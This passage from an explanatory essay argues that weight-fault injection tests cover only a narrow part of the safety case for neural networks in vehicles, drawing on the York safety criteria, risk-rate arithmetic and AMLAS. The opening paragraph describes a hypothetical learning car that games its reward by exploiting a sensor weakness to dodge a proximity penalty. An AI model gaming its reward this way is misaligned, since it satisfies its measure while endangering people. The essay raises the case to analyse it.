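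They also describe a hypothetical car that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which includes a penalty for driving too close to other cars. The car could learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. It would then avoid the penalty while still being in danger, and every weight would hold the value that training gave it. The example illustrates how a network can be dangerous because training succeeded by its own measure.

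The least secure premise is the fourth, since some methods that make a network tolerate weight faults also change how it behaves without them.

Salay and colleagues accept randomly changed weights as a usable fault-injection test, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider random failures the most realistic case for hardware. Both views are consistent with the argument's four premises, which do not require weight faults to be unrealistic.

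### The York safety criteria

Two decades ago, neural networks in medicine, industry and defence could usually only advise people, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe enough to do more. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly tried to set out what such an argument would need. They objected that earlier research had mostly improved networks' performance on test sets without analysing what the networks do.

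Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four criteria support it:

- **G2:** The network maps inputs to outputs correctly. It may cover only part of the intended function, if developers can identify and mitigate all the hazards in that part.
- **G3:** Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that learning something new does not spoil an output that was valid before.
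- **G4:** It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- **G5:** It does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of the input.

In G4, "fault" means an input outside the specified set, so a network could satisfy G4 completely and still fail because of one flipped bit in a weight.

A later version of the criteria replaces "correctly" in G2 with "safely" and lists the faults and failure modes that belong to each criterion.

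| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| G2: safe mapping | A parameter has a wrong value | A valid input produces an undesired and possibly hazardous output |
| | The topology (layers, neurons and their arrangement) prevents the network from learning the function | The output jumps dangerously over a series of inputs |
| | Neurons activate when they should not, or the reverse | |
| | Connections are missing or misplaced | |
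| G3: predictable behaviour | Learning changes weights so that a safe output becomes hazardous | An input that used to be handled safely now produces a hazardous output |
| | An added neuron exceeds the memory limit | Memory overflows |
| | Internal changes make the response too slow | The answer comes too late |
| | The learning algorithm and structure are unsuitable for the examples | Training does not finish in the available time |
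| G4: faulty inputs | The input lies outside the valid region | The output is hazardous, missing or outside the safe region |
| G5: hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, judged only by its output | The same as for G4 |

A wrong parameter value is one of ten entries in the York list of faults, and even that entry is broader than a weight fault. Under that entry, a parameter is faulty if its value contributes to a hazardous function, however it got that value. This includes a weight learned from wrong labels, which an injection experiment would treat as correct because it counts only departures from the trained value as faults.

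Weight-fault tests cover a little more than this one entry. A broken connection is equivalent to a lost weight, so tests that remove weights cover some missing connections, though not those the designers never included. The G3 entry on learning also involves changed weights, but learning moves many weights together in a direction determined by the new data, which random damage imitates poorly. That entry mostly doesn't apply to a network whose weights are frozen before deployment, but it applies again whenever the manufacturer retrains the network for an update.

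The overlap is larger for protective measures than for tests. Kurd and Kelly suggest output monitors and bounds for G5. For example, a limit on how sharply a car may steer at high speed works the same way whether the excessive command came from a flipped bit, a badly trained network or an unforeseen input.

Kurd and Kelly insist that G2 needs an analysis of the network's inner structure, ideally one that connects each parameter to a meaningful function. They consider methods that only vary the inputs and watch the outputs insufficient. Fault injection partly examines the inside of the network, but it shows only which weights the output depends on, not what the network has learned to do with them. An engineer who knows that five weights keep an aircraft controller stable still does not know whether it will respond correctly to an unusual manoeuvre.

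This demand was never easy to meet. The York group proposed building a network from explicit if-then rules, refining it by training, and then extracting the rules again for inspection. That may work for small networks with meaningful inputs, but it is hard to see how it would work for an image classifier with 25 million weights. G2 also requires a complete target function to compare the network with, and pedestrian recognition has none. The criteria are much more useful for identifying what weight-fault tests omit than for filling those gaps.

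### Faults that only appear specific to neural networks

Salay and colleagues ask whether neural networks have kinds of fault that ordinary software does not. Citing the York catalogue among others, they conclude that some of the catalogued faults only seem specific to machine learning. For example, they regard a neuron that randomly changes its connection while the network is in use as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the topology, the learning algorithm or the training set, however, are specific to machine learning.

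They do not discuss wrong weights at this point, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A bit flip in a stored weight is a memory fault that could equally affect other stored data, such as a bank balance. The main remedies are also the same: error-correcting memory and a clean copy to reload from. On this view, weight-fault tests examine only the part of a network's safety for which engineers already had methods.

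That is right about the fault's cause but less accurate about its effect. The number of harmful bit flips depends on the network's number format, structure and few critical weights, so hardware engineers still need experiments on the particular network to complete their calculation.

Salay and colleagues also argue that machine learning brings no new failure modes, because every fault ends in the same kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. This argument could also support weight-fault tests, though they do not use it that way. If all failures look alike from outside the network, testers could damage weights to stand in for any other cause and check whether the rest of the vehicle copes with incorrect outputs.

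Damaged weights are a convenient source of wrong outputs for testing a safeguard such as an emergency brake, which has to work regardless of why the classifier missed a pedestrian. But failures with similar outputs can involve very different values inside the network. Geissler and colleagues' range checks caught nearly all misclassifications from single weight faults and raised no alarms in tests without faults. The checks therefore gave no false alarms, but they also failed to flag any of the images that the healthy network got wrong. A mistake learned in training produces ordinary internal values, so a detector that is nearly perfect for exponent-bit flips can be useless against it.

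### What hardening does to the total

How much the omission matters is partly a question of rates. Take an invented detector that, with no fault in its hardware, causes hazardous events at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Weight faults add another 10⁻⁷ per hour. If $\lambda_f$ is the rate for the fault-free network and $\lambda_w$ the rate from weight faults, and the two seldom coincide, the total is

$$\lambda = \lambda_f + \lambda_w = 10^{-4} + 10^{-7} = 1.001 \times 10^{-4}$$

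The designers now harden the network so well that weight faults cause hazardous events only at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a hundredfold improvement. The total falls to 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴, which is a reduction of

$$\frac{10^{-7} - 10^{-9}}{1.001 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.099\%$$

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 1,000 hours a year, the fault-free network causes 100 hazardous events a year. Hardening the network against weight faults reduces the events those faults cause from one every ten years to one every thousand years. A study of weight faults would rightly report excellent results, but the fleet's accident count would barely change. Reducing the fault-free network's rate by 1% would prevent ten times as many events as the hardening did.

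These numbers are made up, and the result follows from setting $\lambda_w$ to a thousandth of $\lambda_f$. The example is still useful because it shows that the comparison requires both rates, and a weight-fault experiment provides neither.

The two rates can also be compared only if they count the same thing. If the detector processes ten images per second and a flipped weight stays wrong for an hour, one fault can produce up to 36,000 wrong outputs. If 10⁻⁷ were the rate of harmful faults and 10⁻⁴ the rate of hazardous outputs, weight faults could cause up to 3.6 × 10⁻³ hazardous outputs per hour, 36 times as many as the fault-free network produces. The example avoids this mismatch by counting an unbroken series of wrong outputs as one event, but published figures may not be counted that way.

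### A necessary part of a safety case

Researchers who study hardware faults could reply that they never offered weight tolerance as a complete safety case. Geissler and colleagues clearly did not, since they write that certification also requires high tolerance of unknown or adversarial inputs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call robustness to weight faults an overlooked safety problem, not the only one or the largest.

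The reply is fair. A system with unprotected memory can miss its hardware target however well it was trained, so evidence about hardware is necessary. This is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which is only that such evidence is not sufficient.

Even a careful safety case can blur this distinction. The top goal of Geissler and colleagues reads "System is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors" (soft errors are transient faults such as bit flips). Its three supporting goals are that the system detects critical soft errors, mitigates them, and does not make the resulting errors more severe. These goals support only the narrower claim that soft errors add little risk. A detector that misses every cyclist at dusk but has excellent range checks would meet all three, yet it would not be sufficiently safe even without soft errors.

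Their formula for risk has the same limitation. It correctly adds up the expected harm over all types of fault, but any type left out of the sum counts as zero. If the sum includes just bit flips in weights and neuron outputs, a low total shows only that those faults pose little risk.

The term "fault tolerance" is also ambiguous. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate low enough for the most demanding safety levels, so they call for fault tolerance strategies. One example is to use several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals a possible mistake. These strategies target recognition failures, including those caused by poor training. Calling a network "fault tolerant" could therefore mean that it has this kind of protection or that it survives damaged weights, and evidence for one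 does not establish the other.

### Does weight tolerance improve generalisation?

A more ambitious reply is that making a network tolerate weight faults can also reduce other hazards. If a network that tolerates changes in its weights also generalises better, meaning it does better on inputs it was not trained on, then work on weight faults reduces ordinary mistakes too.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Vidot and colleagues describe a family of guarantees called PAC-Bayesian bounds, which concern a weighted mixture of models instead of a single model. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

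$$r \le \hat r + \epsilon\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),\, m,\, \delta\big)$$

Here $r$ is the error on all possible data, $\hat r$ is the error on the $m$ training examples, $P$ is the mixture before training, and $Q$ is the mixture after training. The permitted gap $\epsilon$ grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the mixture.

To connect this to weight noise, let $Q$ consist of copies of the trained network with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ on every weight, and let $P$ be the same noise around zero, with $s$ fixed before training. If $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, then

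$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2} \qquad\text{and, in a common version of the bound,}\qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Tolerating more noise gives a network a better guarantee about its error on new data. For example, with $\|w\|^2 = 100$, 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a network whose training error is still 2% with noise of $s = 0.1$ has an error of at most about 24% on new data. If its training error is still 2% with noise of $s = 0.5$, the limit falls to about 6.6%.

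The experiments weakly support the same conclusion. Training with weight noise improved accuracy on unseen image patches in Murray and Edwards's experiments. Salay and Czarnecki remark that changing weights during training is a form of regularisation, meaning a method that stops a network from memorising its examples. But when Zahid and colleagues trained larger quantised networks with stuck channels, fault-free accuracy rose by at most 0.35 percentage points, although tolerance of the worst fault improved greatly.

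The link between fault tolerance and generalisation can't be strict. Take a ReLU neuron without a bias, whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. If we multiply the incoming weight by 100 and divide the outgoing one by 100, the network computes the same function and so generalises equally well. But when the input is 1, an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight now changes the result by 10 instead of 0.1. Tolerance of fixed-size errors can therefore differ a hundredfold between networks that compute the same function. Errors proportional to the weight, which Murray and Edwards used, avoid this problem because a 10% change has the same effect in both versions.

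A network can also be more robust in one way and less robust in another. Dangarikar and Merkel's adversarially trained networks tolerated lost weights less well than ordinary ones, though the cause is uncertain.

The most serious limitation is that $r$ is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. If one image in 10,000 shows a cyclist at dusk and the network misses all of them, this adds only 0.01 percentage points to $r$, so an upper bound of 6.6% cannot rule out this failure. The bound also does not apply if the training data come from sunny California and the car drives in Norway in winter.

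Salay and Czarnecki list four faults in training procedures: uncontrolled differences between training and operating conditions, failure to handle gradual change in those conditions, a loss function that represents safety poorly, and inadequate regularisation. Training with weight noise could help with inadequate regularisation, but it would not correct a difference between training and operating conditions, such as their example of a camera mounted at a different angle on the test car than on the product. Weight tolerance may therefore reduce some ordinary errors, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce those that come from missing data or the wrong objective.

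### When hardware faults dominate

Suppose instead that the invented detector's fault-free network causes hazardous events at only 10⁻⁹ per hour, while weight faults still add 10⁻⁷. Weight faults would then cause almost all the hazardous events, and hardening the network until they add only 10⁻⁹ would reduce the total from 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or by 98%.

Networks like this probably exist where the task is narrow enough to check completely. Alam and colleagues' network, which performs one step of the AES cipher, has only 256 possible inputs, so a designer can test every one, and any wrong output after that must come from a fault. The ACAS Xu networks are an even better example. They provably satisfied their safety properties without faults, but a single faulty parameter could break the property in most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. For those properties, weight faults matter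 far more than training mistakes, though the properties themselves could be incomplete.

For perception in open traffic, it is hard to show that the fault-free rate is so low. If a system runs for $T$ hours without a hazardous event, its rate is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours, which is feasible for a fleet. Showing one below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million hours, or 30 years for the 1,000 vehicles above, with conditions and software unchanged. A manufacturer who claims that only hardware faults still matter has to justify that claim before using weight-fault tests to draw conclusions about safety.

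The share of failures caused by weight faults can also change during a product's life. Manufacturers can correct a systematic mistake once they have found it. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design in which vehicles record inputs that the network classified with low confidence, so that engineers can improve the training data. If this works well, ordinary mistakes become rarer over the years while bit flips continue at the same rate, so weight faults cause a growing share of the remaining failures. But the vehicles don't record inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and gradual changes to a city's streets can cause new mistakes.

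### Evidence for the failures left out

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides a framework for the evidence that weight-fault tests leave out. It builds the safety case for a learned component in six stages: assurance scope, safety requirements, data, learning process, model verification, and deployment. Each stage needs its own argument and evidence, and most stages come before the model has trained weights to test.

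The evidence for the requirements has to connect what the network must do with the hazards of the whole vehicle. "At least 98% accuracy" does not make this connection, because a missed pedestrian and a misread shop sign count equally. A requirement could instead limit how often the network misses a pedestrian within braking distance, with separate limits for daylight, dusk and rain.

Developers need evidence of both the quality and the coverage of their data. Vidot and colleagues stress that accurate labels are not sufficient if the data represent the operating conditions poorly. In the example of the cyclists at dusk, counting the relevant images would have revealed the problem directly, with less work than any fault-injection campaign.

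For the learning process, reviewers can check for the four training faults that Salay and Czarnecki list. They can also ask whether the network relies on features causally connected to the answer. Average image brightness might predict pedestrians well in a particular data set, for example because people go out in good weather, but no one should accept it as a reason to brake.

The same concern applies to verification, where Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers analyse why each test passed or failed. A network that recognises pedestrians by the pavement behind them passes a test for the wrong reason and may miss someone who steps into the road. Tests must use data not used in training, and if developers can specify at least a partial requirement, they can try to prove that the network meets it. Tests also need to include sequences as well as single images to catch the York failure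 mode in which the output jumps during a series of inputs.

Weight-fault tests best suit deployment, when the network runs on its final hardware. At that stage, developers also need to show that the camera and image processing match those used in training, and that the vehicle can detect inputs unlike any in the training data and respond to them safely. To find difficult inputs, they can run two different autopilots in the same car and record the situations in which the two disagree, as Salay and Czarnecki mention.

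This evidence cannot cover every input. Salay and Czarnecki separate unknown inputs that resemble known ones, such as a familiar street with added snow, from those that resemble nothing in the data. Developers can generate and test examples of the first kind. For the second, Salay and Czarnecki suggest arguing that safety-relevant situations very probably belong to the known or similar cases. That argument is difficult to make for a public road and will usually be the weakest part of the safety case.

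Weight-fault tests don't cover the hazard of a driver who stops paying attention, because the network may be working exactly as required when this happens. Evidence about that hazard has to come from studies of people using the vehicle.
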